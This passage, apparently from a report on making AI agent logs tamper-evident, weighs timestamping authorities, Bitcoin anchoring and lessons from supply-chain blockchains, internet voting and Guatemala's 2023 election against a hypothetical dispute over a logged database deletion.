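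If the hash function is weakening, the vendor has to hash the log itself again with a stronger function, combine the new hash with the old tokens, and timestamp the combination, rather than just put a new signature on the old token. It needs the original records to do this, and it must finish before anyone can break the old function.

A vendor can't repair a missed renewal afterwards. It may also not want to renew the token on a log that makes it look bad, so a customer with a copy should renew the token independently.

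### Whether a ledger proof ages better

A Bitcoin proof doesn't need renewing when signatures become insecure, because only hashes connect the vendor's log to the block header. Bitcoin users sign transactions with elliptic-curve keys, but the proof doesn't rely on those signatures. Someone who learned to forge them in 2034 could still backdate a log to 2026 only by finding a different log with the same digest as one anchored that year, or by rewriting the ledger.

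The proof's hash function, SHA-256, is also likely to fail gradually. The first serious break in a hash function is usually a collision, in which someone constructs two files with the same digest. Researchers did this for SHA-1 in 2017. Once a vendor could find collisions in SHA-256, it could prepare two logs with the same digest and anchor that digest. To replace a log it had anchored years before, it would have to construct a different log that matched the existing digest, which is much harder.

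Brömme uses SHA-512, which produces a longer hash, in examples of long-lived records, while noting that NIST still approves SHA-256. On Bitcoin, the longer hash would strengthen only part of the proof, because the block header and its Merkle tree use SHA-256 whatever the vendor chooses. If SHA-256 became unsafe, the vendor would have to rehash its records and anchor them again in time, just as it would with a TSA's token.

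The proof also works only if the ledger or a trustworthy copy of it survives. All of Bitcoin's block headers so far take up less than 80 megabytes, so an archive could easily keep them. That copy would matter if forged signatures led to mass theft and drove miners away, because the remaining network would be easier to attack. Ethereum depends more directly on signatures, because the participants who replaced its miners in 2022 use elliptic-curve signatures to vote on blocks. If those signatures could be forged, a verifier without a reliable earlier copy might not be able to tell the real history from a fake one.

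Other methods share this advantage. A root printed in a newspaper, or in an email the customer has kept, also needs no signature. A TSA can also use a signature scheme built only from hash functions, such as SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. Its tokens could last about as long as a Bitcoin proof if nobody steals the key. The 14:02 dispute will probably be over before any of this matters. A ledger is more useful for a log that people may need in twenty years, when the vendor may no longer exist and nobody may have renewed the tokens.

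### The December 2026 announcement

Operators may have to plan for ageing cryptography sooner than they expected. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that each company had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography now used online while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the replacements designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

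The statement does not name any algorithm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported the next day that neither the companies nor the US government had explained whether the findings break the affected standards or only weaken them. The findings are therefore no reason to reject any TSA's tokens or any ledger's anchors.

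Operators may not get much public warning of a break. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, relays a Reuters report that the US National Security Agency is considering whether to make researchers submit significant AI-assisted findings to it first. An operator that waits for a published attack could renew its tokens too late.

The new algorithms may have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the real measure of readiness is agility rather than faith in any one algorithm.

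On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised organisations to list the cryptography they depend on, including digital signatures, and warned that keys built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update. For an AI log, the list should cover the recorder's signatures, the TSA's tokens and certificates, any attestation hardware, and the hash function. The vendor can also put all its existing tokens under one Merkle root now, anchor that root on Bitcoin, and get a timestamp for it from a TSA that uses a post-quantum signature. If the undisclosed weakness turns out to affect the old tokens' signatures, the vendor will have evidence that those tokens existed before the attack became public.

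## What blockchain tracking achieved in supply chains

Even if a vendor guards its keys and renews its timestamps on schedule, a genuine record can still be attached to the wrong thing. Companies that trade physical goods know this problem well, and in the past decade many have tried to solve it with blockchains. They planned for every business that handles a product to add an entry to a shared ledger, so that a retailer could trace a bag of spinach back to the farm and nobody along the way could secretly change its history.

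Suppose an inspector signs a certificate for crate 58, which contains organic mangoes. A dealer then sells those mangoes elsewhere and refills the crate with ordinary ones. The certificate is genuine, its signature is valid and its digest matches the one on the ledger, but the buyer gets ordinary mangoes. The same thing can happen with an AI agent's log. If an engineer approved the deletion of a test volume, the vendor could attach that approval to the log entry for deleting a customer's database.

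### The cost of checking the goods

Checking a bitcoin payment costs almost nothing, because bitcoins exist only on the ledger. But someone has to create an accurate digital record of any fact outside the ledger and keep it up to date. Catalini and Gans (2020) call this the "last mile" problem in *Some simple economics of the blockchain*. For example, they point out that linking an online record to a real person costs as much with a blockchain as with older methods. In their view, this is why blockchains had so few uses outside cryptocurrency and finance, despite enthusiasm for using them in supply chains.

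If a buyer pays $5 to have a crate inspected and 10 cents to have its paperwork checked, for example, making the paperwork check free with a blockchain would cut the total by only 2 per cent. The buyer could save far more from a cheaper inspection. Catalini and Gans expect better ways of checking physical facts to become more valuable as digital checks get cheaper. They are most hopeful about sensors that replace human inspectors, and about goods with features that are easy to measure and expensive to fake.

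*Do you need a Blockchain?*, by Wüst and Gervais, uses diamonds as an example of goods that can be checked against a blockchain record. Everledger, a company that registers diamonds on a blockchain, uses each stone's physical properties as a fingerprint. A buyer can measure the stone again and compare the results with the record, so a dealer who swaps it for another risks discovery. The paper reports that Everledger had certified over a million diamonds and described its system as a hybrid of a public and a private blockchain.

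The number of certified stones doesn't show how many swaps the system caught. The fingerprint identifies a stone but not where it came from, so if a smuggler registers a diamond under the name of a legitimate mine, every later measurement will match the false record. Cutting also changes a diamond's measurements, so someone has to vouch that the polished stone and the rough one are the same diamond.

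Most of the protection comes from measuring the stone again. A buyer could check the result against an ordinary database or a signed certificate. The ledger helps if whoever runs the database might alter the fingerprints later, but a timestamping authority (TSA) could protect against that too.

### When an ordinary database would do

Wüst and Gervais, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, set out a series of questions for deciding whether a project needs a blockchain. They distinguish open blockchains, such as Bitcoin, from permissioned ones, where a central body decides who may take part.

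| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the project need to store data? | Continue | No blockchain |
| Does more than one party write the data? | Continue | An ordinary database |
| Is there a trusted third party that is always online? | Let it handle the data, without a blockchain | Continue |
| Are all the writers known? | Continue | An open blockchain |
| Do all the writers trust one another? | A shared database | A permissioned blockchain |

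A further question, whether the public must be able to check the data, determines who can read a permissioned blockchain.

Several companies write to a supply chain's records, but Wüst and Gervais think they could probably always use a trusted third party. Skuchain, a company that sells blockchain tracking, told them that a single source of truth would be enough for most of its features. If no third party is suitable, the companies still know one another, so whether they need a blockchain depends on whether they trust one another.

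Wüst and Gervais point out that a person or machine controlled by one company has to record that the goods arrived in good condition. In their view, a blockchain won't make that entry reliable if the other companies can't trust it, and companies that do trust it can share an ordinary database instead.

This argument doesn't apply when a company records something honestly and later wants to change it, which is common. A warehouse may record a delivery accurately on Monday, when it has no reason to lie, and want to alter the entry on Friday, after the fruit has spoiled and someone has to pay. Its partners can trust the original entry but need protection against later changes. A blockchain would provide that, but so would a timestamp token from a TSA on each day's entries, or a daily digest of the entries that every partner keeps.

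Gerard (2018), in a reply also titled *Do you need a Blockchain?*, similarly thinks that append-only ledgers with cryptographic protection deserve wider use but rarely need to be distributed among many parties. In *Technological insights on blockchain adoption*, Capocasale, Bruni and Perboli (2026) write that companies still commonly choose blockchains that don't fit a project's needs, and that the mismatch often leads to failure. They propose a newer decision framework and use the electric-vehicle supply chain as their test case.

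Only the vendor writes to the log in the 14:02 dispute, so the second question already points to an ordinary database. Anchoring is a different use of the blockchain, in which the vendor keeps its own database and publishes only a digest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the third question, particularly on whether both sides trust a TSA.

### Walmart's mangoes

In October 2016, Walmart and IBM announced two trials of blockchain tracking, one for mangoes in American stores and one for pork in China. LF Decentralized Trust's *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain* is a promotional account from the organisation behind Hyperledger Fabric, the permissioned blockchain used in the trials. It describes how Frank Yiannas, then in charge of food safety at Walmart, bought a packet of sliced mangoes and asked colleagues to find out which farm they came from. They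 took almost seven days to find the answer by calling and emailing suppliers and distributors, compared with 2.2 seconds using the new system.

That is roughly 275,000 times faster, but most of the work was now done before the trace began. Walmart and GS1, which sets barcode standards, had agreed on what information to record, and suppliers had put new labels on their products and entered the data through a website. Finding the farm then meant looking up a record instead of telephoning people.

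Walmart (2018) wrote that under the industry's usual method, each company could trace goods only one step back and one step forward, often from paper records. The trial compared the blockchain with that method, not with a shared database containing the same information. Such a database would probably have been at least as fast, since Wüst and Gervais rate central databases as faster than permissioned blockchains. The famous figure is therefore good evidence for digital records and standard labels, but it comes from a single packet of mangoes and can't show that the blockchain contributed anything.

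In the pork trial, suppliers uploaded certificates of authenticity. LF Decentralized Trust says this brought more trust to a market where authenticity had been a serious problem. But a supplier can upload a forged certificate, or a real one issued for different meat.

Yiannas also chose a blockchain because he thought centralised databases had kept Walmart's earlier tracing systems from growing large. His argument was about persuading companies to join, and the results were mixed. In September 2018 Walmart gave its suppliers of leafy greens a year to start using the system. SupplyChainBrain (2018) put the number of companies affected at more than 100. In an article for CIOReview, Walmart reported that it could trace romaine lettuce from most of its leafy-greens suppliers, and that suppliers of green bell peppers had until summer 2020 to join.

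Growth then seems to have slowed. PYMNTS's *Walmart Puts Pricey Blockchain Food Tracking Platform On Ice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that many small and medium-sized suppliers struggled to join, and adds that the platform had added only one more item in four years. Despite its headline, the article doesn't report a shutdown. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, described the project that January as still going, but more slowly than expected.

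The suppliers who joined did so because their contracts with Walmart required it. Walmart could have required them to join a shared database in the same way, and it has since imposed tracing rules that don't depend on a blockchain. Walmart's *Food traceability*, a guide for suppliers, requires them to send an electronic notice with every food shipment, including batch codes, and to put standard barcodes on cases and pallets. The guide doesn't mention a blockchain, and it lets suppliers send the data by EDI, a long-established way for companies to exchange business documents, or in EPCIS, a standard format for supply-chain events.

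In October 2025, Walmart confirmed that its tracing rules had applied to all food and drink since 1 August, although the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed delaying its own tracing rule by 30 months. Conventional messages therefore have to cover every food product, while the blockchain requirement began with leafy greens and peppers.

Walmart may still use the blockchain for some products, but the system's future looks doubtful. IBM has listed the commercial version, IBM Food Trust, as part of its Supply Chain Intelligence Suite, which it stopped selling on 14 May 2025. IBM's notice ending sales doesn't mention Food Trust by name, and customers with existing contracts may still have the service.

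Ed Bonin, Walmart's director of traceability, told OEM Magazine that the danger is small gaps in the data, scattered across a huge system, rather than one dramatic failure. A blockchain can't fill those gaps, and Walmart's newer spending goes towards collecting data from the goods themselves. *Walmart to deploy 90 million Wiliot IoT tags by end of 2026* (Inklebarger, 2026) describes battery-free tags that monitor the temperature of perishable food. A tag can show that a lorry was too warm, which the haulier might prefer not to report.

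### TradeLens closed although it worked

TradeLens was a platform for sharing shipping documents among carriers, ports, customs authorities and banks. IBM and Maersk, one of the largest container carriers, launched it in August 2018 with 94 other organisations. By mid-2019, according to the analyst firm ABI Research, five of the six largest carriers were using it, and they handled more than half of the world's container volume. According to Wladawsky-Berger, it eventually included 15 carriers, 10 banks and more than 270 port terminals.

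On 29 November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that it and IBM would shut down TradeLens by the end of March 2023. Maersk said the platform worked but couldn't support itself as a business because the whole industry hadn't joined. ABI Research also judged the technology effective. *The closure of TradeLens*, published by the Port of Barcelona's PierNext, concluded that TradeLens had shown that blockchains could solve several problems in tracing cargo.

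Neither the closure nor the platform's technical success is evidence about whether the records were true. None of the accounts above attributes the closure to false records, and software can deliver a cargo list to every port on a ship's route even if the container holds something else.

TradeLens failed commercially, and distrust of its owner may have played a part. A division of Maersk had developed the platform with IBM, so rival carriers had to share data through a competitor's system, although IBM (2021) called it "open and neutral". Wladawsky-Berger observes that the companies in such projects often compete, don't trust each other, and want a say in proportion to their investment. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because most of the largest carriers joined within a year. Wladawsky-Berger also cites the time it takes to introduce a new technology and the difficulty of running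 one application across many organisations.

TradeLens members still had to trust the platform's owner, even with a blockchain. Catalini and Gans argue that members of a permissioned system rely on whoever controls access, much as they would on a traditional platform. They also depend on the owner to keep the system running. TradeLens has shut down, so a carrier that needs to prove next year what a 2021 entry contained will need its own copy and some independent evidence of the date. A digest on Bitcoin would have outlasted TradeLens, but so would a timestamping authority's token stored with the carrier's copy.

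TradeLens and the Walmart trials both used Hyperledger Fabric, so neither tested a public ledger. Their history shows more about getting companies to share records than about anchoring.

### Fewer disputes over freight bills

Defenders of shared ledgers reasonably point out that when several companies record the same event, one company's false entry may conflict with another's entry. If each company signs its entries, the others can tell who made the false one, and that company can't quietly withdraw it later. This gives each company a reason to be careful.

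The best evidence for this argument comes from Walmart Canada, which works with about 60 trucking companies. The two sides often disagreed over bills, which combined fixed and variable charges, and FreightWaves reports that up to 70 per cent of the bills had some discrepancy. A Hyperledger case study describes similar problems in freight transport generally, with 38 per cent of transactions overpaid and disputes taking six to eight weeks to settle. Walmart Canada then adopted a blockchain system from DLT Labs, a Canadian start-up. By Walmart Canada's own count, disputes fell by 97 per cent, which would leave about 2 per cent of bills in dispute if the starting figure was 70 per cent.

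Freight companies had already tried software that compared the two sides' records, but according to LF Decentralized Trust, disputes continued and many ended only when one side gave in. A shared record can work better than this software if both companies agree in advance how to calculate the charges and settle disagreements during the trip, before anyone sends a bill.

Walmart reported the improvement itself, based only on a before-and-after comparison. A shared database with the same rules might have worked as well. An undisputed bill can also be wrong if both sides accept the same mistake. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the retailer wants a low bill and the trucking company wants a high one, so each has a reason to catch the other's errors.

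*Increase supply chain visibility by incentivizing stakeholders to use blockchain* (2020), a student project at MIT, also suggests that blockchain tracking can help. It used a computer model of Walmart's transport network and predicted more complete, on-time deliveries and lower dispute costs, but warned of high set-up costs. Neither these predictions nor the Canadian figures show whether the fear of exposure stops companies from making false entries.

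Some companies still find such systems useful enough to expand. FoodBev Media's *Bunge and BKP expand blockchain-enabled soy traceability programme to Vietnam* reports one example. An expansion shows that a programme has customers, but not that its entries are accurate.

### What carries over to AI logs

An AI agent's actions are easier to record than a crate of fruit. A tool call is already digital, so the recorder can log it without anyone typing it in. Digital objects are also easier to identify than diamonds. A log can include the digest of the file an agent changed, or of the model that made the decision, and anyone with a copy can check that it matches exactly.

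Some last-mile problems remain. A digest can't show whether the engineer meant to approve the deletion. A vendor could also log the name of an expensive model while running a cheap one, just as someone could refill a tracked crate with different goods.

The larger difference is who controls the evidence. A farm, a haulier and a shop keep separate records and have different interests, whereas an AI vendor often controls the recorder, the server and the log. Automatic capture prevents typing mistakes, but the vendor can still change what the software captures. Wüst and Gervais's warning about a machine under one writer's control therefore applies more strongly to the 14:02 entry than to a delivery of mangoes.

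An AI vendor wouldn't reproduce Walmart Canada's result by putting its log on a shared ledger if nobody else recorded the same events. The customer would need its own approval records, or the cloud provider's record of requests, to serve the same purpose as the trucking company's figures.

The mango trial suggests that a vendor that adopts standard records and anchoring at the same time could wrongly credit the ledger with improvements that come from the records. If each approval and the deletion it authorized carried the same request number, an investigator could match them in seconds, whether or not anyone had anchored the log.

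TradeLens failed because too few companies joined. A vendor can anchor its log without persuading anyone else to join, but signed receipts require banks and cloud providers to participate. Walmart solved this problem by making participation a condition of doing business. A large customer could do the same with its AI vendor and cloud provider, but a small car-rental firm probably couldn't.

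## What blockchains achieved in elections

Elections are a harder test for a record than supply chains, because the losing side often has a reason to dispute even an honest count. "Blockchain voting" can mean that people vote over the internet and the system stores their votes on a blockchain, or that people still vote and count on paper and officials use a blockchain only to timestamp records of the count. Anchoring an AI log is much closer to timestamping a count, but the case against casting votes on a blockchain is also relevant because it concerns who controls a record before it reaches the ledger.

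### Votes that change on the way to the ledger

Suppose a voter picks candidate A on a phone infected with malware. The malware displays A on the screen but sends a vote for B, signed with the voter's key. The signature is valid, so the ledger accepts the vote for B and preserves it permanently.

*Going from bad to worse* (Park, Specter and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, argues mainly that voting online, with or without a blockchain, greatly increases the risk of a nationwide failure that nobody can detect. Altering paper ballots takes helpers in many places, but one piece of malware can infect thousands of phones. Supporters hope that online voting will raise turnout. Park and colleagues reply that studies of this are inconclusive, and that any increase would mean giving up the assurance that officials had counted the votes as cast.

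Voters would also have to look after their keys, which they might use only twice a year. *Surprise, blockchains won't fix Internet voting* (ekr, 2023), a post by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, quotes Changpeng Zhao, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In 2020 Zhao said that a blockchain voting app would leave no questions about an election's validity. Two years later, he said that 99 per cent of people who had to hold their own cryptocurrency would end up losing it.

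Blockchains add more ways for a vote to get lost. The computer that receives it may not pass it on, and the computers that assemble blocks may leave it out. If the election shares a ledger with financial traders, an attacker could flood the network with transactions until fees rise and votes miss the deadline. A central server can also fail, but ekr points out that people at least know who is responsible when it does.

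The best argument for a ledger comes from voting systems that publish every encrypted vote on a public bulletin board. Voters can check that their own votes are there, and anyone can check the count using mathematical proofs. Corrupt officials might show Alice a board that includes her vote and show everyone else one that doesn't. This is called equivocation, and putting the board on a public ledger would prevent it. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, has defended this use.

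ekr answers that officials could publish a hash of the board in a newspaper or on television, which is the remedy that Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed for timestamps in 1992. The election already has a central authority, so it doesn't need a network of strangers to agree on the board's contents. This is convincing where the press is free. A ledger would be more useful in a country where the government controls the newspapers and broadcasters, though it still wouldn't protect Alice's phone.

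### Voatz and Moscow

Voatz, an American company, made a phone app that stored votes on a permissioned blockchain. West Virginia let some voters abroad use it in 2018. In February 2020, researchers at MIT reported that an attacker who controlled a voter's phone could see, change or block the vote. Voatz replied that the researchers had studied an outdated version of the app and had never connected it to the company's real servers. A few weeks later, the vulnerabilities were confirmed by Trail of Bits, a security firm working for both Voatz and a charity that had funded the app's trials.

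West Virginia's officials had received warnings before. CoinDesk's *Snake Oil and Overpriced Junk* quotes the general counsel to the state's secretary of state answering one of them with "We've been down this road before". It also reports that nobody has found malicious activity in the 2018 election. That is only mildly reassuring, because the critics mainly worried about an attack that leaves no trace.

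In its September 2019 city parliament election, Moscow used an internet voting system built on Ethereum software. During public tests that summer, the cryptographer Pierrick Gaudry showed that the encryption keys were short enough to break easily. The city's technology department agreed that they were too short, said it had used them only for the trial, and promised longer ones. Golovnev (2019) reports in *An Attack on the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* that the developers fixed the problems Gaudry had found, but shows that the new version leaked some information about each encrypted vote.

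These were flaws in the secrecy of the votes, and a blockchain does not correct them. *Breaking the encryption scheme of the Moscow Internet voting system* (2019) also warns that a blockchain does not by itself guarantee transparency. With a permissioned blockchain, the organisers probably choose the computers that run it and can cut off public access at any time. The same goes for an AI vendor that offers to anchor its logs on a ledger run by its own partners.

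Newer systems drop the blockchain, but the voter's device is still a problem. In November 2025 the Mobile Voting Foundation announced software called VoteSecure. Bradley Tusk, whose charity had funded Voatz's trials, set up the foundation. Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* argues that VoteSecure is insecure too. The paper also describes a weakness in systems that let voters check their votes. If a few voters complain that the system changed their votes, they can't prove it, and officials can't cancel an election on their word. The engineer in the 14:02 dispute, who denies approving the deletion of a database, is in much the same position.

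### Guatemala's tally sheets

Guatemala voted on paper in June 2023, and again in a presidential run-off on 20 August. Volunteers at each polling table counted the ballots in front of party agents and filled in a tally sheet by hand. Staff scanned the sheets, and clerks typed the numbers from the images into a system that published preliminary results.

The country's electoral tribunal feared that somebody would produce a convincing fake sheet, perhaps with AI, and accuse the tribunal of fraud. It therefore arranged for software from a start-up, Simple Proof, to hash each scanned image and timestamp the hash on Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps. *Protecting Guatemalan elections from AI fraud with Bitcoin Blockchain solution* (Cordon, 2024) reports that there were 150,000 images.

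Cordon co-founded Simple Proof and runs the company that installed the system, but the figure is plausible. The first round combined five elections at 24,427 polling stations, which makes about 122,000 sheets, and the run-off added 24,749, for a total of roughly 147,000.

If someone had changed a tally sheet between the polling table and the scanner, the false version would have received a valid timestamp. Even Bitcoin Magazine's *How the Bitcoin Blockchain Is Fighting Fraud In Guatemala's Presidential Elections*, an enthusiastic account, says that the system can't show whether a sheet is valid.

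### A fraud claim based on the wrong time zone

Bernardo Arévalo, an outsider from the Semilla party, won the run-off, which few had expected him to reach. The losing party, UNE, alleged fraud and posted evidence that included a screenshot of Simple Proof's website, which seemed to show a tally sheet timestamped before the polls closed.

According to Bitcoin Magazine, the screenshot came from a device set to a time zone an hour off Guatemala's. The polls closed at 6 p.m. For example, a time shown on the website as 6:40 p.m. on a computer set to Guatemalan time would show as 5:40 p.m. on one set an hour behind. A member of the public looked up the same sheet and posted a screenshot with the correct time.

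The magazine counts this as a success for Bitcoin. The timestamp helped refute UNE's claim, but UNE couldn't have made the claim without it. A reader could have made the same mistake with a token from a timestamping authority (TSA) and corrected it the same way.

Bitcoin's block times were also too imprecise to support this argument. They can be almost an hour earlier than the actual time, so even a genuine block time of 5:40 p.m. would not have proved that the sheet existed before the polls closed at 6. A token from a time-stamping authority (TSA) would have been much better evidence.

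Bitcoin Magazine also suggests using the timestamps to find suspicious sheets. If most sheets reach the ledger within an hour of the polls closing, the few that arrive much later deserve a closer look. On the night of the run-off, the tribunal had processed only 53.9 per cent of the sheets by 7 p.m., an hour after the polls closed, so a one-hour limit would have flagged more than 11,000 others. A later limit might flag a manageable number, but a slow count or a bad connection could also explain a delay. The tribunal's own upload times would also have identified the same sheets.

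### What the observers credited

The Organization of American States (OAS, 2023) sent a mission to observe the election, and its report contains one sentence on the blockchain. In it, the OAS recalls that the mission highlighted the use of the technology to keep the tally sheets unalterable, and adds that the public could download the sheets directly after the election, which "helped refute queries raised by certain actors".

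Simple Proof quotes this sentence in a sales leaflet, but the most natural reading is that the downloads refuted the queries. Elsewhere in the report, the OAS notes that people had widely downloaded and shared the official sheets, without mentioning the blockchain. It also complains that it could not determine the tribunal's formal procedures for sealing the election software and never received technical documents it had repeatedly requested. Timestamps on the images couldn't provide this missing information.

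The European Union's observation mission (EU EOM) describes the hashes as a supplement to the system's ordinary security. Most parties accepted them, but UNE made the unsubstantiated claim that someone had used the timestamping system to tamper with the preliminary results, which shows that a party can distrust the timestamping as well as the count.

Several other checks tested the results directly. The OAS and a Guatemalan observer group found that the preliminary results matched those they had gathered themselves. In early July, after nine parties went to court, electoral boards reviewed the first-round tally sheets and in some cases opened the boxes of election materials. The review led to only minor changes. In Guatemala City, where the board checked every sheet, Arévalo gained 605 votes.

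Members of the public checked the results themselves. *Preserving Elections in Guatemala* (Azpuru and Pinto, 2025) describes how polling volunteers posted photographs and videos of their copies of the results, which matched the official figures. A citizens' project called Fiscal Digital checked every tally sheet the tribunal had published, and paid the 1,763 people who helped a total of just under 0.7 bitcoin. Bitcoin may therefore have contributed more here as a means of payment than as a way to timestamp records.

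### Copies made at the polling table

Party agents held some of the best evidence. In the June round, some polling volunteers refused to let agents photograph the tally sheets, and some agents left before the long counts ended. Semilla had agents at only about 5 per cent of the polling stations the EU mission visited. For the run-off, the OAS recommended that parties have physical as well as technological evidence. The tribunal then instructed volunteers to let agents photograph each sheet and to give them a paper copy of the results. EU observers watched 51 counts. UNE's agents took photographs and received copies at 50 of them, and Semilla's agents did so at 44.

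| Evidence | When people created it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' photographs and paper copies | At the polling table | Changes to a sheet on its way to the scanner, or later |
| Images downloaded by the public | After the tribunal published them | Later changes to the published images |
| Bitcoin timestamp | After scanning | Later changes to an image |
| TSA's token | After scanning | Later changes to an image, with a more precise time |
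| The paper ballots | When people voted | A false count at the polling table |

A photograph can also be faked, but if UNE's agent and Semilla's agent both have photographs of the same sheet and the figures match, forgery is very unlikely because the two parties wanted opposite results. These photographs alone would have protected the run-off at least as well as the Bitcoin timestamps did, and from an earlier moment. The timestamps were more useful in June, when agents had fewer copies.

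The strongest case for an outside timestamp came after the voting. On 29 September, prosecutors who were trying to keep Arévalo from taking office seized 160 boxes containing about 125,000 original records from the first round. If anyone had altered a sheet while the prosecutors held it, its timestamped image from June would have contradicted the new version. So would a copy that a member of the public had downloaded in June, although prosecutors could have questioned whether it was genuine.

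Here Bitcoin had an advantage over a Guatemalan TSA. The prosecutors had raided the tribunal and sought arrest warrants for election officials, so they might also have pressured a local company, but they could not change Bitcoin. A TSA in another country would have given much the same protection.

The timestamps did not end the dispute. El Observador Electoral's *Se ha impedido el golpe de Estado del Pacto de Impunidad* (2024) reports that on 8 December, prosecutors announced that irregularities in the seized sheets made the elections fraudulent. Arévalo took office the following month. Azpuru and Pinto credit this to election workers, observers, protesters and foreign governments, and mention the blockchain only in passing.

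### How a risk-limiting audit tests the result

Officials can check a count against the ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random, read them by eye, and continue until the sample strongly supports the reported winner. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance they accept of confirming the wrong winner.

Suppose officials had audited Guatemala's run-off with a risk limit of 5 per cent. Of the votes for the two candidates, Arévalo had a reported 60.9 per cent and Sandra Torres of UNE 39.1 per cent. One common method, called BRAVO, works as follows:

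1. The auditors start with a score of 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random from all those cast. If it is for Arévalo, they multiply the score by 0.609/0.5 = 1.218. If it is for Torres, they multiply it by 0.391/0.5 = 0.782. A blank or spoiled ballot leaves the score unchanged.
3. They stop and confirm the result when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Until then they keep drawing, or switch to a full hand count.

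If the reported shares are right, this takes about 130 valid ballots on average, out of 4 million. If the two candidates had really tied, a ballot would be equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the average multiplier would be

(1.218 + 0.782) / 2 = 1

A score that doesn't tend to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Torres had really won, the chance would be lower still. A closer result needs a larger sample, averaging about 15,000 ballots for a reported 51 to 49 per cent.

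If volunteers across the country had swapped the two candidates' totals on enough tally sheets to change the winner, every image would still match its timestamp, because nobody changed it after scanning. An audit would probably catch the fraud, because auditors would sample the ballots that voters had marked themselves. But if someone had stuffed the boxes or replaced the ballots, the auditors would be sampling from a tampered set of ballots, so officials also have to guard the boxes and record how many ballots each contains.

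Rivest and John Wack proposed the standard of software independence, which ekr uses to judge voting systems. A system meets it if an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Hand-marked ballots, followed by a proper audit, meet this standard for the count. Timestamping the results doesn't help a system meet it.

### Screven County, Georgia

Simple Proof has since found customers in the United States. In November 2024, Screven County, Georgia, used its service to anchor the county's presidential election results to Bitcoin. The company's leaflet quotes a Forbes article from that month, which described the aim as "an immutable and transparent record of the vote count".

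Such an anchor would reveal any later change to the county's files. But a county also reports its results to the state, and parties and journalists copy them on election night, so a change would be hard to hide even without the anchor. Georgia carried out a risk-limiting audit of the presidential election that same month, which provided evidence about whether the count itself was right.

Georgia counted all its paper presidential ballots by hand after the 2020 election, but ekr observes that many people still believed there had been fraud. The mathematics behind anchored AI logs is likewise unlikely to persuade a customer who already distrusts the operator.

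### What could serve as the paper ballot for an AI log

A paper ballot is good evidence because the voter marked it or could check it, the counting software can't alter it, and officials keep it for a recount. In the 14:02 dispute, the closest equivalents would be an approval signed with the engineer's own key and the cloud provider's record of the deletion request.

The customer could also borrow the idea of a random audit. Each month, it could pick 100 approvals from the vendor's log and ask the engineers concerned whether they had given them, or look for their signed copies. If 3 per cent of the logged approvals were false, the chance of finding at least one would be

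1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The vendor would have to give the customer a digest of the whole month's log before the customer chose the sample, so that the vendor couldn't correct the chosen records first. An email would be enough. The customer should also sample the cloud provider's records to catch deletions missing from the log.

Random checks detect widespread errors well but are likely to miss a single false record. In an election, the margin determines how many votes someone would have to falsify to change the winner, whereas an AI dispute may depend on one record. If only one of 10,000 logged approvals is false, a random sample of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of including it. The customer should therefore check every approval of a high-impact action, such as deleting a database.

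That is easier with AI logs than with votes, because a vote has to stay secret. A voter can't safely take home a signed receipt showing whom they voted for, since someone could buy the vote or punish them for it. The engineer's approval doesn't have to be secret from the vendor or the customer, so both can keep a copy signed by the engineer. The contract could say that an approval without the engineer's signature doesn't count. The vendor would then have to produce the signature, and the engineer wouldn't have to prove they had refused.
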